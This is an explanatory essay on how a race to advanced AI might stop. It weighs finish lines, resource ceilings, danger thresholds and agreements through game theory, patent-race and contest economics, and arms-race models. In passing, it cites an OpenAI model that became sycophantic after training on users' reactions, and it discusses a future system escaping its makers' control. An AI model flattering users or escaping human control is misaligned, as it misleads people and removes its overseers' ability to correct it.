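# Where a Race to Advanced AI Stops: Limits, Danger Thresholds and Agreements

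## What it means for a race to stop

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The leading American companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and their Chinese competitors include Alibaba and DeepSeek. The American and Chinese governments stand behind their companies and treat AI as an instrument of national power. People in the field use "the frontier" to mean the most capable current systems or the level of capability they have reached.

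The racers describe their destination in different ways, so it is far from obvious what would count as the end of the race. Company leaders mostly speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do the whole range of intellectual work that people do, or of superintelligence, which would greatly exceed people at nearly all of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", as Semafor reported. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by the philosophers Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), reports that Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. It also notes that superintelligence has no settled definition. Governments talk more about their position relative to rivals. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports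 that President Trump has warned that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage. China has emphasized open models and practical applications, according to the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026).

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Amodei discussed slowing down on a panel at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on January 20, 2026, according to the Forum's transcript. Hassabis thought AGI was perhaps five to ten years away. He said that a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the transition right, but that this "would require some coordination". Amodei, who thought one to two years possible, replied, "I prefer your timelines." When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told him that he could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at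 a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with them. He proposed ending sales of advanced chips to China, which would leave a contest between himself and Hassabis that he was "very confident that we can work out".

Minton Beddoes closed by suggesting that everyone should hope for more time. "I would prefer that," Hassabis replied. "I think that would be better for the world." The Forum's transcript and Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) both attribute the reply to Hassabis, but *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), credits it to Amodei.

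Hassabis went further in a separate Davos interview that week. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. "I think so," he said, and added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees". The blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes the newsletter of the writer Robert Wright, who remarked that this is easy to say when nobody expects the others to be willing. He is right that the offer was easy to make, but its form still matters, because a race ends differently if companies want to stop when the others do than if they want to race regardless.

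### Four meanings of "stop"

A prediction that the race will stop can mean that someone will reach a finish line, after which rivals can no longer catch up. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems and the leader pulls away. Minton Beddoes asked about this at Davos, contrasting a winner-takes-all threshold with a "normal technology" in which followers can catch up. Hassabis did not expect a normal technology, but he said it was unknown whether AI could fully close the self-improvement loop, because research that depends on robots or physical experiments can move only as fast as the hardware. Whether a finish line exists depends largely on how big a lead anyone can build and hold.

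The race could also hit a ceiling, a limit of money, hardware, energy or method that keeps development from continuing at the same rate, whether or not anyone wants it to slow. Early in 2026, shortages of high-bandwidth memory, the fast chips that feed data to AI processors, were already slowing development. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". A ceiling can rise when someone builds another factory, and it may not limit all racers equally. Amodei's chip proposal amounts to a plan to lower the ceiling for one side so that companies on the other side have room to slow down.

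A break point is the value of some quantity, such as danger, cost or the size of a lead, at which a racer's best option changes from continuing to stopping. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms for which each advance brings more profit but also raises the chance of a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. While the danger is low relative to the profit from another step, each firm prefers to keep developing whatever its rival does. Past a certain level of danger, each prefers to stop if the other stops too.

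Finally, a binding agreement can stop a race. In October 2025, prominent researchers and public figures signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. The parties to an agreement need some way to check that everyone is keeping it, which has drawbacks. In November 2026, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak objected on the same panel that a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

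These endings can work against one another. A developer who believes in a finish line has a reason to speed up just when a cautious one would be looking for a break point. Reaching a break point also does not guarantee that the race stops, since two developers can both be willing to stop but continue because each is waiting for the other to stop first.

### Stopping and slowing

Hassabis and Amodei discussed a slower race on their panel, while Chang asked about a halt. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which presents a second model by the same two economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), puts both on one scale. Each firm chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing). Safety research and the institutions around it advance at a fixed speed in between, and a firm that keeps its capabilities level with them is pacing. If safety work moves at half the top speed of development, pacing means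 running at half speed indefinitely. If the frontier is also already a year of full-speed work ahead of safety, the firms must first pause for two years so that safety can catch up.

The effect of a pause depends on where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that the risk lies in developing the next system, so once both firms have stopped for good, they face no further risk and keep their profits. A firm that stops alone is still exposed to whatever its rival builds next. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a system whose capabilities have outpaced safety stays dangerous for as long as that gap lasts, even if nobody trains anything new. The first assumption fits the fear that some future system will escape its makers' control, while the second fits a danger such as criminals misusing a model already in circulation. Since September 2026, when Amodei called for "pacing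 the frontier", most public proposals have been to slow development rather than stop it.

### Two racers and four numbers

Game theorists study situations in which the best choice for each side depends on what the other does. Their central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, because each friend would be worse off going to the other shop alone. The theory does not predict which shop they will choose.

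Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each stop or race. The numbers below are scores for how well each does, with A's first. Only the ranking of the scores matters.

| | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by racing. Racing is one point better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by stopping. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race. Promising to stop does not help, because each side gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

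The result changes if a racer who goes on alone gets 2 instead of the 4 in the table, perhaps because a lone racer still runs a serious risk of losing control of what it builds. If B races, A should still race. But if B stops, A now gets 3 by stopping and only 2 by racing, so A should stop. There are two equilibria, one with both stopped and one with both racing. This is a coordination game, in which each side wants to stop if, and only if, the other stops too. Hassabis described this situation to Chang.

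The race can go on in this second game too, since whoever stops first, alone, drops from 1 to 0. With these numbers, A does better by stopping once it puts the chance that B will stop above one half. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), a paper on rivalry between the United States and China over superintelligence, gives joint restraint a much higher score of 10 each, against 1 each for a joint race, 2 for a lone racer and 0 for the side left behind. (The printed table makes sense only if the column player's score comes first, the reverse of the usual order.) Because both sides have more to lose from racing on those numbers, each needs less trust in the other, and stopping is the better choice once the chance that the rival will hold back is above one in nine.

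In a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by cheating, so someone has to punish it. In a coordination game it can be enough for each side to see what the other is doing. Amodei said that an agreement would be hard to enforce, and that problem is far worse in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which table is right

Much of the dispute about AI is over which of these tables describes the real race. Roussel and colleagues set out to challenge the view that racing is best whatever the rival does. They cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be true, but it does not show which table is right, because stopping alone against a rival who races is a mistake in both. The tables differ in what a racer gets by going on after the rival has stopped.

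People who expect the lone racer to gain a controllable superintelligence and dominance over everyone else will give racing alone a payoff of 4. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is inconsistent. If a technology could dominate a nuclear-armed rival, they say, the rival might go to war to prevent it, its makers might fail to control it, and whoever ran it at home would hold enormous power. They concede that racing can look rational. Suppose the American government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If domination by China counts as badly as losing control, racing is the safer choice unless a treaty can bring the 20 percent below 10.

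Their case is weakest in assuming that governments are well informed and agree with them about the danger. A government that thinks control will be easy is playing the first game, whether or not it is right, and one such government is enough to cause a race. If A faces the 4 and B faces the 2, A races whatever B does, and B, knowing this, races too.

Some people would even dispute that joint racing is worse than joint stopping. In a single round of the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), joint racing is better, since two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 points each and two who both develop safely earn 1 each. Game theorists call this arrangement Deadlock, and it poses no dilemma. Over a whole race, two players who are always unsafe earn 68 points each on average if nothing goes wrong, and two who are always safe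 earn 59. But unsafe development also builds up a chance of losing everything, and once that chance passes about 13 percent, both players would do better if both were safe, even though unsafe play remains tempting in every round.

Together with *Racing to Ruin*, this suggests that as danger rises, the same two racers might move from Deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma and then to a coordination game. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a high enough cost of losing control leads to another stage, where each side prefers to stop even if the other does not. In all these models, rising danger moves the game toward stopping. We cannot tell from them where the real race is now, because that depends on how dangerous the next systems are and how dangerous the people in charge believe them to be.

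It also depends on who is racing, since companies compete for profit and states compete for security. Amodei thought the rivalry between companies could be worked out but the one between states could not. Standard theories of international relations give him some support, because a government's worst outcome is to be at the mercy of an adversary and it has no higher authority to appeal to, whereas a law can hold every company in a country to the same rule. The Bennett School essay argues nearly the opposite. It describes companies as being in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and calls it misleading to project that fight onto nations that could all grow richer from the technology. In practice, each race makes the other harder to stop. Reddy (2026), in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, describes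 companies that cannot slow down because of other companies, and countries that cannot impose restraints because of other countries. A government could pass a law that lets its own companies stop together, but it has little reason to while it fears what the other government's companies would do next.

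## How competition for profit limits itself

If we set governments aside for now, the AI race is a contest between firms seeking profit. James Lewis, in an essay for the Washington think tank CEPA, thinks this describes most of the race, and argues that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success. Such firms have a reason to limit their spending that is unrelated to danger. A firm will put another dollar into research only while it expects more than a dollar in return. Each extra dollar usually brings in less than the one before, so the firm eventually stops when the next dollar would only just pay for itself.

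The return on research can be larger than the profit it adds. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm can earn if it invests in research and what it would earn if it did not. A company that makes $10 billion a year, and would lose all of it by falling behind, therefore has an incentive to invest worth $10 billion a year even if its profits never rise. Much of the spending in a race can go toward keeping up with rivals.

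### Patent races

In the late 1970s economists began to model firms racing for a patent. Loury's *Market Structure And Innovation* (1979) and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz (1980) used nearly the same model, which Vickers's doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), describes in detail. Several firms try to make the same invention. The first to succeed gets a prize V and the others get nothing. Each firm chooses and pays for its research effort once, at the start. Discovery depends on luck, but more effort makes it more likely at every moment, and a firm's chance of being first equals its share of the firms' total effort.

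A firm's expected profit is xV/(r + X) − c(x), where x is its effort, X is the total effort of all firms, V is the prize, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future money and c(x) is the cost of its effort. Costs eventually rise faster than effort, so profit peaks at some level of effort, and no firm wants to exceed it. A bigger prize makes every firm try harder. An extra rival lowers each firm's chance of winning, so each tries a little less, but total effort rises. If anyone may enter, firms keep joining until expected profit is zero. Dasgupta and Stiglitz compared this outcome with what a planner who cared about the whole economy would choose, and found that the market might have too many firms or too few.

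The effect of an extra rival depends on when firms pay their costs. In Lee and Wilde's (1980) model, firms pay as they go until one succeeds, which is closer to how AI companies work. An extra rival then makes every firm work faster, though each may still spend less overall because the race ends sooner.

In all of these models, no firm can fall behind, because the chance of a discovery tomorrow depends only on tomorrow's effort. A firm that has searched for five years without luck is no closer to a discovery than when it began. Vickers remarks that these are not, strictly speaking, models of races, because past effort counts in a race.

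*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that when past research counts towards winning, even the smallest head start can end a race. In its model, the prize would repay one firm's research but not two firms', and one firm starts slightly earlier. Neither can speed up, so the leader will always be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. The follower can work out that it will have to quit then, so it quits at the start. But this holds only if the follower cannot overtake the leader. If the research has two stages, and a lucky follower may finish the first before the leader does, both may keep competing until one of them finishes it.

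*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) models two firms that take turns paying to move towards a finishing line. Once one firm is far enough ahead, the other gives up, and the leader carries on at the pace it would have chosen without a rival. Whether a firm is far enough ahead depends on each firm's distance from the line, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how much its progress costs, so a firm can be further from the line and still drive its rival out. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) adds luck to the race. The leader then works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes.

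Vickers's thesis includes a small numerical example in which the first firm to complete three steps wins. The table shows how hard each firm works when the prize is worth 100 and the leader has one step left.

| Steps the follower has left | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 67 | 67 | 50% |
| 2 | 38 | 25 | 80% |
| 3 | 17 | 7 | 94% |

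A one-step lead cuts the two firms' combined effort by about half, and a two-step lead cuts it by more than four fifths. A race for profit can therefore die down well before firms reach any limit on funding, if one firm takes a clear lead and the others see no way to catch up.

### What the last dollar buys

Gordon Tullock's 1980 contest drops the finishing line but keeps the assumption that a firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Corchón's *The theory of contests* solves it for any number of contestants. If a firm spends x to win a prize worth V, and all the firms together spend S, its expected profit is V × x/S − x. One more dollar raises its share by (S − x)/S², so the firm keeps spending until V(S − x)/S² equals 1. When n equal firms all do this, S is nx, so x = V(n − 1)/n².

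With two firms and a prize of $100 billion, each spends $25 billion. Suppose one of them added another billion. Its chance of winning would rise from 50 percent to 26/51, or 50.98 percent, and the difference is worth $0.98 billion, slightly less than it cost. Saving a billion would be a mistake too, because it would lose the firm about $1.02 billion in expected winnings. More firms bring the total closer to the prize:

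| Firms | Each spends ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) | Expected profit of each ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

Together, n firms spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, which is always less than the whole. New firms join only while the expected profit beats what they could earn elsewhere. If each could make $4 billion in another business, five would enter and a sixth would stay out. Weaker firms drop out sooner. By Corchón's formula, a third firm spends nothing if it would have to spend twice as much as two equal competitors for the same effect.

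Even with a limit, firms can spend more than is sensible. If both firms in the first row spent $5 billion instead of $25 billion, each would still have an even chance of winning and would be $20 billion better off. But each could then gain by spending more, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. The limit also rises with the prize, so the same two firms would spend $250 billion each for a prize of $1 trillion.

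### When spending outruns the prize

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) made famous a game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay and gets nothing. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) shows how the bidding can pass a dollar. In its example, A has bid 95 cents and B a dollar. If A quits, A loses 95 cents, but if A bids $1.05 and wins, A loses only 5 cents. So A bids, and B then has the same reason to go higher. Shubik recommended playing the game with a large, cheerful crowd at a party, where people tend not to calculate until two of them have bid.

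Careful players do better. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, proved that the auctioneer does not expect to collect more than the dollar is worth in any equilibrium. In some equilibria, two bidders escalate until they have lost everything they could have gained. In better ones, the lowest of three bidders repeatedly outbids the top two, and all three gain something. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, studied contests in which the biggest spender always wins and each player does best to keep its spending unpredictable. Total spending does not exceed the prize on average, but it does in 44 to 50 percent of contests.

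In an AI race, as in a dollar auction, competitors cannot recover what they have already spent. A company that has spent $90 billion competing for a $100 billion prize should spend another $20 billion if that would guarantee winning, because it would then lose $10 billion overall instead of $90 billion.

Firms can also spend more than the prize is worth, even if each makes the right choice at every stage given what it believes. Suppose the two firms in the Tullock contest have each spent $25 billion when an advance convinces both that the prize is worth $300 billion. If their earlier spending still counts towards their chances of winning, each raises its total to $75 billion. If the prize then turns out to be worth $100 billion after all, the firms have together spent $150 billion, which is $50 billion more than it is worth.

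Nobody knows how profitable AI will be. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a law review essay by Goldstein and Salib (2026), describes a hypothetical 2045 in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue but compete so hard that they keep only 1 percent of it, or $100 billion, as profit. At a 20 percent margin, each would make $2 trillion. How much it is worth spending now to become one of the four depends heavily on whether AI companies will be able to charge much more than their costs.

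### Are AI models becoming interchangeable?

Sellers of an interchangeable good, such as wheat, can compete only on price. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, see signs that AI models are becoming interchangeable too. They report the view that users switch between models for cost and convenience, and observe that the labs change places on the leaderboards every month. They also cite a Google engineer's internal memo titled "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". They give no figures on how many customers switch.

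Prices have fallen. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, its more capable successor, released in August 2025. Competitors that follow at lower cost add to the pressure on prices. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in late 2024 for just over $5 million, while GPT-4, a weaker model from 2023, had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. Critics objected that the $5 million leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's method.

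The research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. It also reported in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. If both rates held, a frontier model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $125 million to match in two years, when the largest training runs would cost $8 billion.

A company that falls behind in AI therefore has an option that the patent-race models do not allow. Instead of quitting, it can drop back and follow about six months behind for a fraction of the money. In early 2026, Goldstein and Salib put Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen among the followers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier. Each of these four frontier companies could plausibly have claimed, at some point in the previous two or three years, to have the world's best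 model.

Goldstein and Salib mention users who find the personality of Anthropic's Claude less frustrating than ChatGPT's, though they cite only one user's write-up. They also expect many people to pay for more than one model. They treat these preferences as another reason no single firm will serve everybody. But preferences also let a firm charge more to customers who prefer its model, which increases the potential profit and gives firms more reason to keep spending.

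The leading firms' income was still well short of what they were raising to spend. Goldstein and Salib cite reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $25 billion by March 2026 and that Anthropic was narrowing the gap. In February, OpenAI had raised $110 billion from investors and Anthropic $30 billion. Goldstein and Salib concede that the leading companies are losing a lot of money, but attribute the losses to investment in research and growth. They compare perhaps $1 billion for a training run and some $5 billion for serving users with more than $10 billion of revenue, and conclude that training costs do not keep rivals out.

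That is a fair account of one model, but if followers catch up within six months, the leader has to make the investment again for each new model. The firms can pay this recurring cost of staying ahead only while investors believe in a large prize and cover the shortfall.

### The case for a lasting monopoly

A monopoly would also end the race for profit, because the one remaining firm would have no rival to outspend. Several scholars expect something close to a monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, see features of a natural monopoly in machine learning, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Its customers also supply data that can improve the model and attract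 more customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect concentration because existing firms control the specialized infrastructure and skills that an entrant needs.

Goldstein and Salib reply that a fixed cost deters rivals only if it is large compared with the market, and that a copycat's cost falls too fast to deter it. If the cost of laying railway track had halved every eight months, they say, competitors would soon have built their own lines. They also think the argument about user data is out of date. Since late 2024 the main way to improve a model has been reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Progress then depends on how many good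 practice environments engineers can build. Training on users' reactions can do harm, as OpenAI found when one of its models became sycophantic. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data might matter again if models have to learn jobs such as electrical work by directing people on site.

Arbel and Tokson add that knowledge spreads between firms. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, its first "reasoning" model, but releasing it in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. Customers also want different things, including low cost, speed, style and reliability, which leaves room for several sellers. Arbel and Tokson think AI that improves itself could give one firm a lasting lead, but only if the gains compound exponentially, which they doubt.

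The lead has changed hands often enough so far to support both papers. But Vickers found that fierce price competition can itself produce a dominant firm over a series of inventions. Suppose the leader can make a product for $10 and the follower for $12, and a new method would cut the cost to $7. The firm with the lower cost takes the whole market by charging just under the other's cost. If the follower gets the method, it sells at just under $10 and makes almost $3 per sale. If the leader gets it, it sells at just under $12 and makes almost $5. The leader will therefore pay more for the method, and its lead grows. Under milder competition, where both firms stay in business, the follower can have more to gain, provided that the gap and the invention are both small, and then the lead keeps changing hands. Vickers assumes the winner owns its invention outright, but an AI company may have only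 months before others copy its invention, which should make dominance harder to keep.

Monopoly and perfect competition would both slow the race. A monopolist has no rivals to outspend, and firms selling identical goods at cost have no profit to gain by spending more. Goldstein and Salib draw on the work of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, to argue that innovation is fastest in between, where firms face enough competition to push them and keep enough profit to make the effort worthwhile. They think the AI industry may be near that point now, and they see this as a strength of the industry. If they are right, competition is less likely to limit itself soon.

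### Harm to people outside the firms

All these models include only the firms' own gains and losses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates product accidents, which harm a firm's customers, from accidents that harm other people. Customers can take their business elsewhere, so the market adds to the legal pressure on a firm to be careful. Market pressure does much less to prevent a catastrophe whose victims never bought anything from the firm.

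The law also has a limit, because a firm cannot pay out more than it has. If a company worth $400 billion runs a 1 percent risk of doing $2 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $20 billion. But the company can lose at most $400 billion, so its own expected loss is only $4 billion, or less if it expects a government bailout. Trout adds that AI companies see the fight for market share as a matter of survival, which skews their research budgets, and that young industries attract overconfident founders.

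Trout proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together, so that they pay for some of the risk through premiums. Trout works for an AI underwriting company and therefore has an interest in this proposal, but the point about limited assets does not depend on that proposal.

Firms also ignore much of the good they do. In Goldstein and Salib's 2045 scenario, most of the gains from AI go to people other than the companies and their shareholders, and firms that overlook such gains may do too little research. But a catastrophe can do many times more harm than the firm itself could lose. Fudenberg and Koh's model includes no loss from a disaster beyond the two firms' profits, so even if the firms stopped together at the point that suited them both, they would have ignored the harm to anyone else.

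## How competition for security differs

A company that falls behind in the AI market can follow the leaders at lower cost, sell itself to one of them or go into another business, and at worst its owners lose their money. A state competing for security cannot switch to another business. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, borrows a comparison from the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who observed that a fox chasing a rabbit is running for its dinner, while the rabbit is running for its life. The rabbit therefore has more reason to be fast.

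The firms in the previous section compete for profit, so the value of the prize limits what they spend. A government that fears domination by a rival has no comparable sum to weigh against its spending, and it may give up a large part of its country's income before it accepts defeat. A race for security can still stop, but usually for other reasons.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from Rousseau's story of hunters who will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others go hungry. Everyone likes stag best, so this is a coordination game. Cooperation is harder for states than for the hunters. A government that sincerely wants peace cannot bind its successors, so a rival has to allow for whoever comes next. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself also make other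 states less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma.

A navy alarms every country with a coast, whereas bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any shore and cut off any country's colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy before World War I, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks the British were half right. Germany had built its fleet against Britain, but the British fleet had always threatened German trade and colonies.

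Fear can also narrow the options that officials consider. A British army memorandum of 1903 considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It compared three outcomes. If Britain built alone, it would gain an advantage. If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned a fourth possibility, that neither side would build.

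The dilemma is more severe for some states than for others. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, was relaxed about upheavals on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, claimed a right to supervise its neighbors' internal affairs. Leaders' sense of their vulnerability matters as much as the vulnerability itself. Opponents of a crash program to build the American hydrogen bomb believed that the country had a wide enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union go first, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Much of the argument over AI is about the same question, whether a country can safely let a rival go first.

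Jervis argues that how intensely states compete for security depends largely on whether attack is easier than defense and whether observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

| | Attack is easier | Defense is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons for attack and defense look alike** | Arms races and first strikes are likely, as in Europe before 1914 | States threaten each other somewhat, but all can be reasonably safe; most of history |
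| **They look different** | Peaceful states can arm without alarming others, but aggression may pay | Peaceful states have little to fear and aggressors reveal themselves |

He placed Europe before 1914 in the top left because its leaders believed that attack had a great advantage. Trench warfare proved them wrong, but they had based their arms race on that belief.

The missile submarine is Jervis's main example of a weapon that can ease an arms race. Land-based missiles can destroy other land-based missiles before they are launched, so when one side builds more, the other has reason to do the same. A submarine's missiles can hit cities but are little use against other submarines. If both sides rely on submarines, each can decide how many missiles it needs without counting the other's. But Jervis warns that a belief in the advantage of having more missiles can be self-fulfilling, because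 leaders who think they have an edge will be bolder in a crisis.

### Relative gains

Suppose an agreement would make one country $10 billion richer and its rival $20 billion richer. The first country may still refuse, because the rival could spend the $10 billion difference on weapons. In a passage quoted in Open University teaching material, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that states will not cooperate, even when both would gain a lot, while each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities. Scholars who hold this view call themselves realists.

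In the 1980s, opponents of the realists, among them Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane, argued that self-interested states could cooperate without a world government. States deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish cheating, and international institutions can help them spot it. Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) replied that this misread the realist argument. States do fear cheating, but even when a state expects everyone to keep a deal, it may refuse because the deal would strengthen its rival more.

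A small change to the coordination game from the first section shows how much this can matter. In that game, two sides that stop together get 3 each, two that race get 1 each, and a side that races alone gets 2 while the other gets 0. If these numbers are treated as amounts and each state subtracts half of its rival's score from its own, stopping together is worth 1.5, racing alone is still worth 2, racing together is worth 0.5 and stopping alone is worth −1. Each side now does better by racing whatever the other does, so the coordination game has become a prisoner's dilemma. This happens once the weight on the rival's score exceeds one third. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, where stopping together is worth 10 each, the weight would have to exceed 0.8. A state that sees a great deal to gain from joint restraint can therefore care a lot about its rival's gains and still want to stop.

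That calculation treats jealousy as a fixed taste. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced it instead to states' circumstances. In his model, states care only about their own welfare, but a rival could use today's gain to attack tomorrow. If war would be too destructive to be worth starting, the rival's gain does no harm and cooperation is possible. If war would do little damage, the same states behave as if they cared only about relative position. Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, debated how widely such models apply. Grieco thought that Powell had left out other reasons for states to worry about relative gains. Snidal defended his finding that the worry shrinks as the number of states grows. Among many states, one that refuses every deal that helps a partner slightly more will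 fall behind those that accept such deals.

Snidal's reasoning implies that relative gains should matter most in a contest between two leading powers, such as the United States and China in AI, while Powell's implies that their importance depends on whether an AI lead would let a state attack with fewer losses.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and a Quaker, drove no army to war but served in an ambulance unit in World War I, where he began to write down the causes of war as equations. His best-known pair describes the arms of two countries, x and y, as they change over time:

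dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation is how fast the first country adds arms. The country adds them faster when its rival has more (k measures the strength of this reaction) and more slowly when its own arms already cost a lot (a measures that cost). The last term, g, is a standing grievance, which leads the country to arm even against an unarmed rival. The second equation describes the other country in the same way.

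Suppose that both countries have a cost of 1 and a grievance of 1. If both have a reaction of 0.5, arms stop changing when 0.5x − x + 1 = 0, so both settle at 2. If both have a reaction of 1.2, each unit of arms on one side provokes more building on the other than its own cost discourages, and arms never settle. Starting from nothing, the two cases develop like this:

| Time | Arms of each side, reaction 0.5 | Arms of each side, reaction 1.2 |
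|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

The break point for two equal rivals comes when the reaction equals the cost. Just below it, the race still stops, but at a high level. Each side settles at 10 when the reaction is 0.9 and at 100 when it is 0.99.

When the countries differ, arms settle if the product of their reactions is less than the product of their costs. So a calm country can halt a race with a nervous one. If the nervous country has a reaction of 1.2 and the calm one 0.5, the product is 0.6, and arms settle at 5.5 for the nervous country and 3.75 for the calm one. The calm country ends up with fewer arms, which a government worried about relative gains will reject.

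Richardson tested the equations on the years before World War I. The combined defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary were £199 million in 1909. They rose by £5.6 million the next year, then by £10.1 million, £23.8 million and £50.3 million, to reach £289 million in 1913. The increases grew roughly in step with the total, as the unstable case requires. From these figures, Richardson estimated that the goodwill between the two alliances could have offset about £195 million of spending. By that estimate, the race began because spending in 1909 was about 2 percent above the level that goodwill could offset.

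The fit is striking, but four increases are very little evidence. Smith explains that arms would grow in the same way if each country's generals and manufacturers pushed up spending regardless of what the rival did. Later researchers found only limited support for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan fitted them fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Richardson described the equations as an account of what people would do "if they did not stop to think".

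The equations also assume that each side reacts at once. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) adds a delay to every reaction, including each country's reaction to its own costs, and finds that delay alone can make a stable balance unstable. In the case above that settles at 2, the limit is π/3, or about 1.05 units of time. If the unit is a year, governments that take more than about thirteen months to respond will overshoot, and any small gap between them will turn into widening swings, with each side pulling ahead in turn. The model is simple, but the result is relevant to a technology that advances faster than governments buy equipment or pass laws.

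### How past arms races ended

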